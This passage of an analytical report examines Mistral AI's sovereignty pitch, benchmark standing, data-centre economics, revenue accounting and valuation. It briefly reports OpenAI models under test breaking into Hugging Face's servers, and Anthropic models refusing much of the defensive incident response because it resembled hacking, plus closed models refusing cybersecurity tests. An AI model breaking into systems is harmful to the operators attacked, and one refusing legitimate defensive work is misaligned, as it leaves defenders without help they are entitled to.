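| Whose law reaches it? | American and European | Mainly European | That of the countries where the buyer operates |
| Who can switch it off? | The supplier or the US government | Mistral or a European authority | No outsider, though a paid licence can end |
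| Who controls the model? | The supplier | Mistral | The buyer can keep and adapt it, but Mistral trained it |

The last column shows the strongest version of Mistral's offer. Maier (2026) writes in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that whoever runs a model's weights (its parameters) decides where the data goes.

Self-hosting has limits, though. A company that installs the model in an account with Amazon or Microsoft is again exposed to the CLOUD Act, and its cloud provider can still cut it off. If the buyer has American operations, a US court may be able to demand the data from the buyer directly. A large company that runs Medium 3.5 also needs a commercial licence, so Mistral could end its right to use the model, though it couldn't delete the copy on the company's servers. Having a copy of one model doesn't guarantee access to later models or to the chips needed to run them. A buyer also can't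 learn everything about how Mistral trained the model from its parameters.

### Which events raised the demand?

Europeans were already nervous when Mensch made his forecast in an interview on 22 January 2026. On 17 January, President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including France, until the United States could buy Greenland. He dropped the threat at Davos on 21 January. The dispute, though unrelated to software, made people ask what else Washington might use as leverage.

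A popular estimate at the time was that the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had used it in his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. The estimate covers Asian suppliers as well as American ones and isn't specific to AI. It gives a rough idea of how much business European companies could win in principle, but doesn't measure how many buyers want to switch.

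The clearest warning came in June. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the technology that foreigners can obtain, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access and restored it on 1 July. European companies and governments had been scrambling to get Mythos, which could find weaknesses in software and carry out whole attacks by itself, and so could help defenders fix the weaknesses first. Mensch called the episode "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*

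It was a good advertisement for Mistral, since no government could have remotely removed a model that a customer had already downloaded to its own data centre. But the scramble for Mythos showed that European buyers will accept dependence on an American supplier when its model can do something that no European model can.

### Did sales follow?

There is some evidence that Europe's wish for independence from American technology drives demand for Mistral's products, but most of it comes from Mistral. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, said that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. These customers fear that someone could cut off their access to closed models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Bergqvist similarly told Landauro and Howcroft in September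 that politics had affected access to AI in the past and that companies should protect their supply chains.

There is less independent evidence. In a survey that the research firm Gartner published in November 2025, 61 per cent of IT leaders in Western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. The survey covered cloud services, and it measured intentions, which IT departments often take years to act on. The best example among the tenders is the "sovereign" AI framework that French universities are planning, but they haven't chosen a supplier yet. Germany has talked a lot about digital sovereignty but has not committed to buying from Mistral.

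In September, three months after the Anthropic suspension, Mistral was still aiming for the same $1 billion of ARR as in February. If the suspension had brought a rush of new contracts, Bergqvist would have had good reason to raise the target. But large organisations buy slowly, so some contracts prompted by the June suspension may not appear in revenue until 2027.

Mistral's growth in 2025 fits the sovereignty explanation better, because it followed Trump's return to office and a year of trade disputes. But American AI companies also grew quickly without promising European independence. Anthropic's run rate rose about ninefold in 2025, from roughly $1 billion to $9 billion. Mistral grew faster, but from a tiny base, and much of its growth may have come from companies everywhere starting to spend heavily on AI.

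Customers who fear being cut off from American technology won't necessarily choose Mistral. In July, OpenAI models undergoing tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Its staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but those refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. Mistral recommends open models for this kind of emergency, but Nolan reported that the team switched to one from the Chinese company Z.ai.

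### Would these customers have bought from Mistral anyway?

Some customers would have chosen Mistral even without wanting independence from American technology, but probably not for the price. Mistral's models are cheap per token, but a task can still be expensive if it takes many tokens. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, puts the average cost of a task in its index of general ability at $2.06 for Large 4 on its highest setting. In October the firm measured $1.27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored more than twice as high. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026), which covered the preview of Large 4, also named running cost as the model's biggest flaw. The final version costs about half as much per task as the preview did.

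Price is an even weaker explanation for demand from customers who host the models themselves, since most of them probably pay more than they would for the API, as the insurer in the earlier example does.

Control and customisation account for much more of the demand. ASML's chief executive gave them as his reasons for choosing Mistral, and the two banks' decision to host the models themselves suggests that they had similar reasons. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that does a lot of government work, tested Large 4 for finding weaknesses in source code. In a statement that Mistral published, it praised the model's cost, the support for customisation and the option of keeping data where clients' rules require. Booz Allen gave much the same reasons as the European customers, even though an American firm has no need to become independent of American technology.

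*Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, a column that Le Monde Informatique adapted from Computerworld in June, argues that companies will eventually expect AI to be as secure, predictable and controllable as their other IT, and that Mistral has an advantage in meeting those expectations. According to the column, Mistral would be a poor bet if the AI market were only a race to build the biggest model.

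Mistral's support for European languages is a weaker explanation for the demand. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That should help a customer who works in Estonian or Maltese. But the leading American models also write good French and German, and Mistral has not shown that customers choose it for its languages.

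Mistral's engineers are a more persuasive reason to choose it. Many companies need the kind of help that CMA CGM gets from Mistral's staff more than they need a slightly better model. OpenAI and Anthropic also send engineers to customers, but a big French company may well get more attention from Mistral, because one large contract matters more to Mistral than to them.

Europe's wish for independence can explain only part of the demand, because Mistral also sells outside Europe. Those sales brought in about 40 per cent of its revenue according to Nolan, or 25 per cent according to figures that Mensch gave the French inquiry from memory. Some of the customers outside Europe also want to avoid relying on the United States. Mistral's co-founder Timothée Lacroix said that the company was "seen as more neutral" because it comes from Europe, but also that its pitch was "not really about not being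 American" (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*).

Europe's wish for independence from American technology may account for roughly 33 to 38 per cent of Mistral's revenue. This range is based on two assumptions: that all of Mistral's public customers are European and chose it for independence, and that a third of its revenue from European companies depends on the same motive. Public bodies bring in about 20 per cent of software revenue. If the same share holds for total revenue and Europe accounts for 60 per cent of that total, European companies bring in 40 per cent. A third of that is about 13 per cent, which, added to the public share, gives about 33 per cent. If Europe accounts for 75 per cent, the result is about 38 per cent. The "third" is a guess, and replacing it with a half would raise the range to between 40 and 48 per cent.

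Mistral doesn't act as if this demand were guaranteed. In *European AI: A playbook to own it*, a set of policy proposals from Mistral, Mensch warned of surveillance, economic decline and "strategic weakness" if Europe stayed dependent on foreign technology, and called for measures to "drive demand for homegrown AI". Mistral would have less need for such measures if its customers were already abandoning American suppliers.

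### How far behind are Mistral's models?

They are a long way behind the best American models and some way behind the best Chinese ones. The table shows scores from Artificial Analysis, measured between late October and early December 2026. The index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Company | Score | Can customers download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | 65 | No |
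| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, United States | About 62 | No |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, United States | 60 | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 | Not yet in late October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 32 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 32 | Yes |
| Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | Yes |
| Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | 5 | Yes |

The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and the next two from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). When Mistral previewed Large 4 in October, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the model scored 38, but on an older, easier version of the index. The article also called Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China.

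Large 4 does better at coding. It roughly ties with GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents while using 47 per cent fewer tokens, according to Mistral. Mistral also commissioned blind comparisons of code, in which graders preferred Large 4 to each of three Chinese open models but preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to it in 78 per cent of cases.

Its results in cybersecurity are more mixed. Stock called it the best open-weight model for that work, but two Chinese open models are ahead of it in Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. Mistral reports that the model scored higher than any other on one cybersecurity test. That is partly because several leading closed models refuse the task and score near zero, as Maier pointed out. A security team may reasonably prefer a model that doesn't refuse, but the score is weak evidence that the model is the most skilled.

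On 8 October, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). The gap has grown since then. The leading model scored 58 in late October, 32 points above Large 4, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By early December the lead was 39 points.

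Mistral looks very unlikely to catch up with the American companies within a few months, though Mensch's optimism has some basis. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 Nvidia chips, which Stock called "a fraction" of what competitors use, and it scores 21 points more than Medium 3.5. More chips should bring further gains, but the American companies are adding chips too. The three weeks of extra training after the preview improved Large 4's coding a lot but raised its overall score by only one point.

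The low scores matter less for revenue than they might seem to. Bergqvist says Mistral was on track for its target before it released Large 4, so customers had signed up for earlier models like Medium 3.5. Scientific research tasks make up a quarter of the index, and a shipping company doesn't need a model that is good at them to process cargo documents. But customers are now giving AI agents longer and harder jobs, on which a weak model fails more often. They may accept a slightly worse model for the sake of sovereignty, but probably not one that can't do the work.

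### How independent is Mistral itself?

Mistral trains and runs its models on Nvidia chips. Lacroix admitted that Europe has no equivalent and described the aim as "getting control where we can", Gerut reported. If the US government blocked exports of AI chips to France, the chips already in French data centres and customers' copies of the models would keep working. But Mistral would struggle to expand or to train better models. It therefore protects its customers much better against a sudden cut-off than against a long dispute with the United States. Mistral also sells computing capacity to Microsoft, so part of its growth depends on an American customer.

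American investors are a smaller problem. PSG Equity, a Boston investment firm, jointly led the September funding round with Samsung and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, and Nvidia also owns shares. 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026) noted that Mistral is funding its European ambitions with European, Asian and American money. But a minority shareholder can't usually order a French company to hand over data or drop a customer. The risk would be greater if an American company bought Mistral.

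Since August, Mistral has hosted GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This can fit a plan for European sovereignty because Z.ai has no control over the copy that Mistral runs in Europe, though customers do have to trust a model that a Chinese company trained. ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026), a Russian report, treated the inclusion of Chinese models in such a plan as something of a joke.

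Stock has questioned whether companies should do that. He told Nolan that someone could tweak a model to leak a company's secrets and that Chinese models might later face export controls. Leaks are a real risk if the model works as an agent with internet access, but a much smaller one if it runs on an isolated server. Export controls would affect only future releases, since Stock himself argues that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public. His warnings are also awkward for Mistral because it sells a Chinese model to its own customers.

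### Who else sells sovereign AI?

American cloud companies are responding to the same worries. Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with staff in the EU and systems separate from its other regions. Amazon still owns it, so the CLOUD Act remains a concern. In France, Google supplies technology to S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls. S3NS has the French security agency's SecNumCloud certification, which requires protection from non-European laws. This deals with the legal problem more convincingly than Amazon's approach, but S3NS still needs Google's software updates.

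OpenAI and SAP announced a similar service for the German public sector in September 2025, to run in data centres operated by an SAP subsidiary. OpenAI also released open-weight models that year under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a European company can download one and keep using it without anyone being able to withdraw it.

Mistral's closest rival may be Cohere, now that it has merged with Aleph Alpha. Like Mistral, it lets customers run models on their own systems and sells mainly to companies and governments. A German ministry that wants to avoid American AI could buy from Cohere and support jobs in Germany, an advantage that Mistral, which is based in Paris, would find hard to match.

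## What does Mistral's move into data centres add to its revenue, and what does it cost?

Data centres will probably add little to Mistral's revenue in 2026, because Mistral hasn't yet built most of the capacity that customers have agreed to buy. Within a few years they could bring in more than its software does. But Mistral has to pay for the chips before it earns anything from them, and it keeps much less of each euro from renting out computing power than from selling a software licence.

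### How does renting out computing work?

Mistral started its computing business, Mistral Compute, in June 2025. It buys servers with Nvidia chips, connects them into clusters and sells access to the clusters. Some customers rent the chips to train or run their own models, while others pay by the token for models that Mistral runs. Partners provide the buildings, transformers and cooling.

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can supply, in megawatts (MW). Mensch assumes two kilowatts per chip, so one megawatt runs about 500 chips and a gigawatt (1,000 MW) runs about 500,000.

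In May 2026 Mensch gave the French parliamentary inquiry a rough account of the economics, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. He said a gigawatt of data-centre capacity takes $50 billion of investment over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion a year from digital services. That leaves a gross margin of about 50 per cent after paying for the computing. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost. These figures are for a well-run operator at roughly gigawatt scale, so Mistral's much smaller sites may do worse.

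Another of Mensch's figures implies a far thinner margin. He told the inquiry that renting half a chip, which uses about one kilowatt, costs €10,000 a year. At that price a gigawatt brings in €10 billion a year, or about $11.6 billion, and the gross margin is 14 per cent. Mensch was speaking in round numbers and may have been inconsistent. But the gap makes sense if the lower figure is the rent for bare chips, since a customer who buys tokens also pays for the model and the software around it.

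### Can the same chips serve customers by day and train models by night?

Mensch argues that they can, and that this gives Mistral an advantage over companies that only rent out chips. Office workers use AI mostly during the day, but a chip costs almost as much when idle as when busy.

On Mensch's figures, a 10 MW cluster that costs $100 million a year would bring in $200 million if customers used it around the clock. If they used it for only twelve hours a day, it would bring in $100 million and just cover its cost. Training Mistral's own models in the other twelve hours would add no revenue, but it would save the company from paying for other chips for that work.

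The saving is probably smaller in practice. Training a large model uses thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, and interrupting the run every morning would slow it down. Customers who have reserved capacity may also want it at any hour, and those in Asia work during the European night.

Reinforcement learning fits the idea better. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, such as correcting a program, and learns from the scored results. Much of the work is running the model, so Mistral can fit it around customers' requests more easily. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning played an important part in the progress Guillaume Lample described when Mistral previewed Large 4.

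### Where are the data centres, and who is paying?

Mistral aims to have 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030. The sites it has talked about so far are much smaller.

| Site | Power | Partner | Opening | Known financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | 44 MW | Eclairion | In use since early 2026, with the new chips due by June | $830 million loan |
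| Les Ulis, near Paris | 10 MW | Digital Realty | Due between July and September 2026 | Not published |
| Borlänge, Sweden | About 25 MW | EcoDataCenter | 2027 | €1.2 billion investment |
| A further site in France | 80 MW | Not published | 2027 | Not published |

These add up to about 159 MW, so Mistral needs roughly another 40 MW to reach its target for 2027. The 80 MW site makes up half of the total, and Mensch described it to the inquiry only as a project for the following year.

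The first site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, is the most advanced. Mistral was already training models there by its May conference, according to VentureBeat (2026). In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for the site. This was its first debt, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). At two kilowatts each, the chips would use about 28 of the site's 44 MW. Mistral hadn't disclosed what share of the power they would take or the terms of the loan, according to Laurent's *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (2026).

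VentureBeat described the Les Ulis site as a centre for inference, the running of trained models. Days later, Alsop (2026) reported in *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* that the data-centre company Digital Realty would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus. The size, area and timing match, so this is almost certainly the same project. If it opened on 1 October and customers filled it at once, it would add about $50 million to 2026 revenue at Mensch's rate. Even that estimate is high, because some of the work would move from computing that Mistral already rents elsewhere, which would lower its costs without raising its sales.

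Mistral also has a link to Campus IA, a proposed 1.4-gigawatt site at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Mensch told the inquiry that the company had a "very minor" role and a tiny stake. The campus would supply the big cloud companies as well as Mistral, so it does not count as Mistral's own gigawatt.

VentureBeat put the planned investment in France and Sweden at €4 billion, about $4.65 billion. At Mensch's figure of $50 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 93 MW, less than half of the 2027 target. The full gigawatt would cost around €43 billion. Mistral's own capital spending was expected to be about €1 billion in 2026, and the €3 billion it raised in September would cover only about 7% of the full cost. It therefore needs to borrow, and lenders want to see that customers have already committed to pay.

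### What will the Swedish project bring in?

Mistral expects more than €2 billion of revenue over five years from Borlänge, an average of about €400 million a year. That is almost half of its $1 billion ARR target.

Mistral's Swedish data centre can't add revenue in 2026. Mistral is leasing the capacity from the Swedish company EcoDataCenter, and the first facilities will open in 2027, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). In May, Mensch listed the site among the clusters Mistral already had, but VentureBeat reported that month that the site would be under development through 2027. A customer could sign a contract or pay a deposit for Swedish capacity in 2026, but Mistral can't deliver the service until the machines are running. If the whole site opened on 1 July 2027 and filled immediately, it would earn about €200 million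 that year.

The forecast is close to what Mensch's rule of thumb gives for 25 MW:

25 × $20 million = $500 million a year, or about €430 million

His rule also gives an investment of $1.25 billion, or about €1.08 billion, not far below the €1.2 billion Mistral announced. The forecast is therefore plausible on the company's own assumptions, but these are demanding, because Mistral would have to keep the site nearly full and sell most of its capacity at the higher price. At his lower figure of €10,000 per kilowatt, the site would bring in €250 million a year, or €1.25 billion over five years, barely more than the investment.

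### What has Microsoft agreed to buy?

Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing, as Dastin reported for Reuters. Azure customers will be able to build software in Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft took no new stake in the company.

The joint press release *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership* (2026) says Microsoft will use part of Mistral's growing capacity, which will include thousands of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Microsoft already combines its own data centres with leased ones and capacity from other companies, so this looks like an ordinary way for it to meet demand in Europe. The two companies will also look for business customers together and fund trial projects.

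The companies did not disclose the deal's exact amount, currency, length or payment schedule, as BTW Media pointed out, and Mensch declined to give Dastin any specifics. Even a $2 billion deal spread over five years, or $400 million a year, would pay for about 20 MW at Mensch's higher price or 34 MW at the lower one. It could therefore fill a site as big as Borlänge.

Microsoft is more likely to pay about the lower price. It has its own cloud software and sales staff and is one of the world's largest buyers of computing, so it has little reason to pay Mistral much more than the rent for the chips.

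### What are European Compute Units?

Mistral announced European Compute Units (ECUs) on 11 August 2026. A customer commits to spending over several years and in return gets access to capacity that Mistral has yet to build. The customer can use that capacity for any product on Mistral Compute.

ASML, CMA CGM, Caisse des Dépôts, the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus and the French IT consultancy Capgemini committed for around five years with no early exit, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. The article took those terms from an interview with Timothée Lacroix.

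ECUs help Mistral borrow. Mensch had told the inquiry three months earlier that a company can raise debt and build faster than its rivals if it knows who will buy its tokens over the long term. Mistral argued to customers that together they could support infrastructure on a scale that none could secure alone. In return, the signatories should get reliable access to computing if it stays scarce, but they take the risk that Mistral delivers late.

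Outsiders can't tell how much demand the deals represent, because Mistral hasn't published the capacity, prices or delivery dates. The chief executives' statements don't help much either. Rodolphe Saadé of CMA CGM mostly praised the AI tools his staff already use, and gave no figure for computing.

ASML, CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts also have direct or indirect stakes in Mistral. They may well need the computing, but they also gain if their commitments help Mistral borrow and grow. Amadeus and Capgemini have no publicly known stake, so their commitments are better evidence of what an ordinary customer wants.

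### When do these promises count as revenue?

Mistral can recognise the revenue only as it provides the computing. Suppose a company signs a five-year, €100 million contract in August 2026 and pays €10 million in advance. The five years start when its capacity opens on 1 July 2027.

| Measure | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received in advance | €10 million | €10 million |
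| Recognised revenue for the year | Nothing | €10 million |
| Run rate | Nothing | €20 million |
| ARR, counting only services in use | Nothing | €20 million |
| ARR, counting signed contracts | €20 million | €20 million |
| Total contract value | €100 million | €100 million |

Until the capacity opens, the advance payment is a liability in Mistral's accounts, because the company owes the customer a service. If the customer later leaves some capacity unused and can't carry it over, Mistral could usually still recognise the revenue for having kept it available. If the contract lets the customer save unused capacity for later, Mistral would have to defer some of the revenue.

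Run rate can't include any of this early, because a data centre that hasn't opened has no monthly sales to multiply.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is easier to inflate, and a five-year commitment that can't be cancelled would be an obvious contract to count early. Mistral hasn't said whether it counts such commitments early.

Mistral had probably not included the Microsoft deal in its ARR by September. If ARR had grown steadily from February, it would have been about $725 million by then, and adding $400 million a year from Microsoft would have taken it past $1 billion. Yet Bergqvist said only that Mistral was on track to get there by December. The deal could have been included if it is spread over many more years, or if the rest of the business had grown much more slowly. Mistral could still decide to include such commitments in its year-end figure.

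The collaboration with Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN is even harder to count. *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) values it in the "hundreds of millions of Euros" but doesn't specify who pays whom. The two companies plan to develop models together, starting with cybersecurity and voice, and to sell AI to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia. Mistral will also explore using HUMAIN's data centres, which could make Mistral a customer as well as a supplier. Much of this depends on later agreements, so the whole amount can't be assumed to be future revenue.

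### Is Mistral profitable?

Mistral will almost certainly not make a profit in 2026. Mensch told the inquiry that the company was spending €1 billion on research and development that year. If Mistral grows steadily to $1 billion of ARR, its revenue for the year would be about €563 million, more than €430 million below its research spending alone. It also has to pay for its sales staff, its engineers at customers' offices and the computing it sells.

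Mistral's reported loss could be smaller than this suggests. Mensch didn't say whether the €1 billion includes chips for training. If it does, Mistral would spread their cost over the years it uses them. For the same reason, the €1 billion of capital spending expected for 2026 won't all count as a cost in that year. Spread over five years, it would come to €200 million a year.

There is no good public figure for Mistral's loss. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Mistral has indicated it is not yet profitable because of high computing costs. The site is a weak source, and it puts yearly revenue at only $200 million, half the run rate Mensch gave in February. But Mensch's own spending figures also suggest that Mistral is not yet profitable.

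Revenue from computing will add less to profit than the same revenue from licences. When a bank renews a €10 million licence for a model it runs itself, Mistral keeps most of the money after support and sales costs. If another customer spends €10 million on tokens from Mistral's servers, Mistral keeps about €5 million at Mensch's 50 per cent margin. If that customer spends the money on renting bare chips at Mensch's lower price, Mistral keeps only about €1.4 million.

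### What could go wrong?

Idle chips are the most obvious danger, because Mistral has to repay its loans whether or not anyone uses the chips. The 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel would bring in about €276 million a year if Mistral rented them all out at €20,000 each. The terms of its €722 million loan are private, but assuming equal yearly payments over five years at 8 per cent interest, Mistral would owe about €181 million a year. It would have to rent out almost two-thirds of the chips just to cover those payments, before paying for electricity or the building.

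Mistral won't rent out all of its chips, because it uses some to train its own models. Those earn no rent, so its other income has to cover their share of the loan. Selling tokens would bring in more per chip than renting, and Nvidia's use of some of the capacity should also help.

If the site fails, Mistral's software business should be safer than it would be with an ordinary loan, though the company could still lose chips it needs for training. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, described the loan as the first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips in Europe. Lenders in such a deal rely mainly on the project's own income and assets for repayment and have only a restricted claim on the rest of the company.

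Delays are also likely on some sites. Europe is short of grid connections, and The Next Web listed slow planning, building costs and a lack of skilled workers among other obstacles. Partners can change their plans too. The British-founded company Fluidstack was supposed to help set up Bruyères-le-Châtel, but Laurent cited a Bloomberg report that it had since scaled back its French plans to focus on the United States. That site went ahead anyway, but a year's delay at a later one would postpone its revenue by a year while interest accrued on any loans.

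The chips also lose value quickly. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) points out that an infrastructure company has to replace them before they get too old. Mistral bought GB300 chips in March 2026 and plans to install the next generation, Vera Rubin, in Sweden in 2027. Once customers can rent the newer chips, they will probably pay less for the old ones. Five-year contracts that customers can't exit protect Mistral from lower prices for a while, but by the time they end, it may have to borrow again to stay competitive.

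Mensch doesn't think demand will be the problem. When members of the inquiry asked about an AI bubble, he replied that customers kept needing more tokens than they had planned, and that chips, memory and electricity were all in short supply. But he said that a company investing $50 billion in a gigawatt of capacity needs to get $100 billion back, which requires its customers to gain $200 billion of value. He said the industry had "not completely" reached that point.

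### Is Mistral becoming an infrastructure company?

Forkast calls Mistral a European version of a "compute landlord", a business that earns money by renting out chips. FW.MEDIA argues that Mistral has in effect changed businesses, and that controlling more of the technology widens its market but also adds costs, competitors and dependencies. As a data-centre operator, Mistral has to find sites and electricity and keep thousands of machines running reliably for customers, in addition to securing the researchers, data and computing time it needs as a laboratory.

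Mistral says its models still come first. Its September funding announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026), describes advanced research as the foundation for its infrastructure and products. Lacroix told the May conference that computing capacity was getting scarce and that Mistral was securing it for itself as well as for customers. Mensch wants Mistral to eventually rely entirely on capacity it builds itself, according to Gear Live (2026).

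Large 4 supports Mistral's side of the argument, since a company that only rented out computing power wouldn't spend heavily on a trillion-parameter model and then give the parameters away. FrenchWeb adds that the research makes the computing business more credible, because Mistral's researchers face the same technical limits as the customers who rent its machines.

The critics may still prove right about where the money comes from. If Mistral reaches 200 MW and sells half of it, computing would bring in about $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year, more than the whole company's ARR target for 2026. Mistral would use much of the other half itself, since Mensch says training takes tens of megawatts.

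His case for the strategy depends on profit margins. He told the inquiry that basic cloud services earn too little for a small company to build a large business on them, so it has to start with high-margin AI and add lower-margin services later. The ECUs fit this plan fairly well, since customers can spend them on Mistral's own AI products. The Microsoft agreement fits it less well. If Microsoft mainly wants chips for its Azure customers, Mistral could gain a great deal of revenue from the business with its lowest margins.

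## Was a valuation of about €12 billion reasonable for Mistral's revenue?

The valuation was reasonable by the standards of other AI companies, though those standards are generous. In September 2025 investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, or 39 times its reported ARR. Anthropic's investors paid almost as much per dollar of revenue that month. Mistral's price made sense only if the company kept growing quickly for years. A year later, new investors were willing to pay more.

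### Where did the €11.7 billion come from?

The valuation dates from Mistral's Series C, its fourth round of funding. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral, lists the earlier three rounds as €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December and €600 million in June 2024. The 2024 round valued the company at €5.8 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €1.7 Billion Series* (2025).

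Mistral raised €1.7 billion in its Series C at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, which includes the new cash. Investors therefore valued the existing business at €10 billion, 72 per cent more than fifteen months earlier.

ASML invested €1.3 billion, three-quarters of the round, for a stake of about 11 per cent. Because so much of the money came from one buyer, the price is weaker evidence of Mistral's value than one set by many competing bidders, although venture capital firms such as General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz also took part.

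ASML gave business reasons for investing. It described the partnership as going "beyond a traditional vendor-client relationship". It also received an advisory seat on Mistral's strategic committee, filled by its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen. In *Financial performance*, part of ASML's annual report for 2025, Dassen wrote that ASML couldn't get the full benefit of AI without outside partners. He praised Mistral's model for its help with programming and said Mistral's teams understood how ASML's engineers work.

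ASML could easily afford the investment, which cost less than an eighth of its €11.0 billion free cash flow for the year. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development. If Mistral's tools saved 5 per cent of that, or €235 million a year, the savings would match the price of the stake in about five and a half years, before subtracting what ASML pays for the tools. But ASML could have made the same savings as an ordinary customer, without buying any shares.

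### How did Mistral compare with its rivals?

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue or ARR. Mistral's was 39 in September 2025, based on ARR of €300 million. That same month, Anthropic announced a funding round at a $183 billion valuation and put its run rate at over $5 billion, so its multiple was just under 37.

By February 2026 Mistral's multiple had fallen to about 34, because its run rate had reached $400 million and its valuation hadn't changed. Asplund compared it with three rivals around that time:

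| Company | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Growth over a year | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, January 2026 | $13.8 billion | $400 million | About 20 times | 34 |
| Cohere, 2025 | $7 billion | $240 million | 3.9 times | 29 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | About 9 times | 27 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $500 billion | $20 billion | 3.3 times | 25 |

Mistral was the most expensive of the four relative to revenue, but not by a huge margin. At Anthropic's multiple, it would have been worth $10.8 billion, or $3 billion less. It was also growing fastest, although it had started from only $20 million.

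Anthropic's valuation and revenue figures were both recent, but Mistral's valuation was several months older than its revenue figure. This makes Mistral's multiple look lower than it was when investors agreed the price.

A bigger uncertainty is that Mistral's actual sales in September 2025 may have been far below its ARR, perhaps only about $115 million a year. Investors would then have valued the company at nearly 120 times sales. They presumably knew which contracts the ARR included, but outsiders comparing Mistral with Anthropic don't.

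Mistral's high-margin licence income helps justify a higher multiple, but that argument will weaken as revenue from its data centres grows.

### Why would anyone pay 39 times revenue?

Investors are buying a share of all Mistral's future profits, and this year's revenue may be a tiny part of what it eventually earns. If Mistral reaches $1 billion of ARR in December 2026, the Series C valuation will have been less than 14 times that figure. If ARR had instead grown at the slow pace that public figures suggest for autumn 2025, it would be about $530 million, and the multiple would be about 26.

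A five-year example shows how much depends on growth. Suppose an investor bought in at a valuation of €11.7 billion, and five years later the market values Mistral at ten times its revenue. This assumed multiple is better suited to a mature software company that is still doing well. The table starts from ARR of €300 million.

| Growth each year | ARR after five years | Valuation at ten times ARR | Investor's yearly return |
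|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | €9.6 billion | €96 billion | 52 per cent |
| 58 per cent | €3.0 billion | €30 billion | 20 per cent |
| 30 per cent | €1.1 billion | €11 billion | −1 per cent |
| 20 per cent | €0.75 billion | €7.5 billion | −9 per cent |

An investor who wants a return of 20 per cent a year, which is modest for such a risky company, needs Mistral to grow by about 58 per cent a year until 2030. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, which would be good for most companies, the investor would lose a little money.

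Slower growth is worse than the table shows, because buyers also pay a lower multiple for a company that has slowed down. If Mistral grew by 30 per cent a year and the market then paid six times revenue, it would be worth €6.7 billion, and the investor would have lost more than 40 per cent. Mistral also keeps raising money by issuing new shares, which reduces an early investor's return by leaving them with a smaller part of the company.

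On this arithmetic, the Series C price was demanding but not absurd. To meet the company's target, Mistral's ARR has to roughly triple between September 2025 and December 2026, and that alone would put it well ahead of the 58 per cent path.

### What did investors pay in September 2026?

A year later, Mistral raised €3 billion in a Series D led by Samsung Electronics. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) put the post-money valuation at €21.3 billion, while Mistral announced only "more than €21 billion". The new investors included the private equity firm Advent and funds managed by BlackRock, and ASML invested again.

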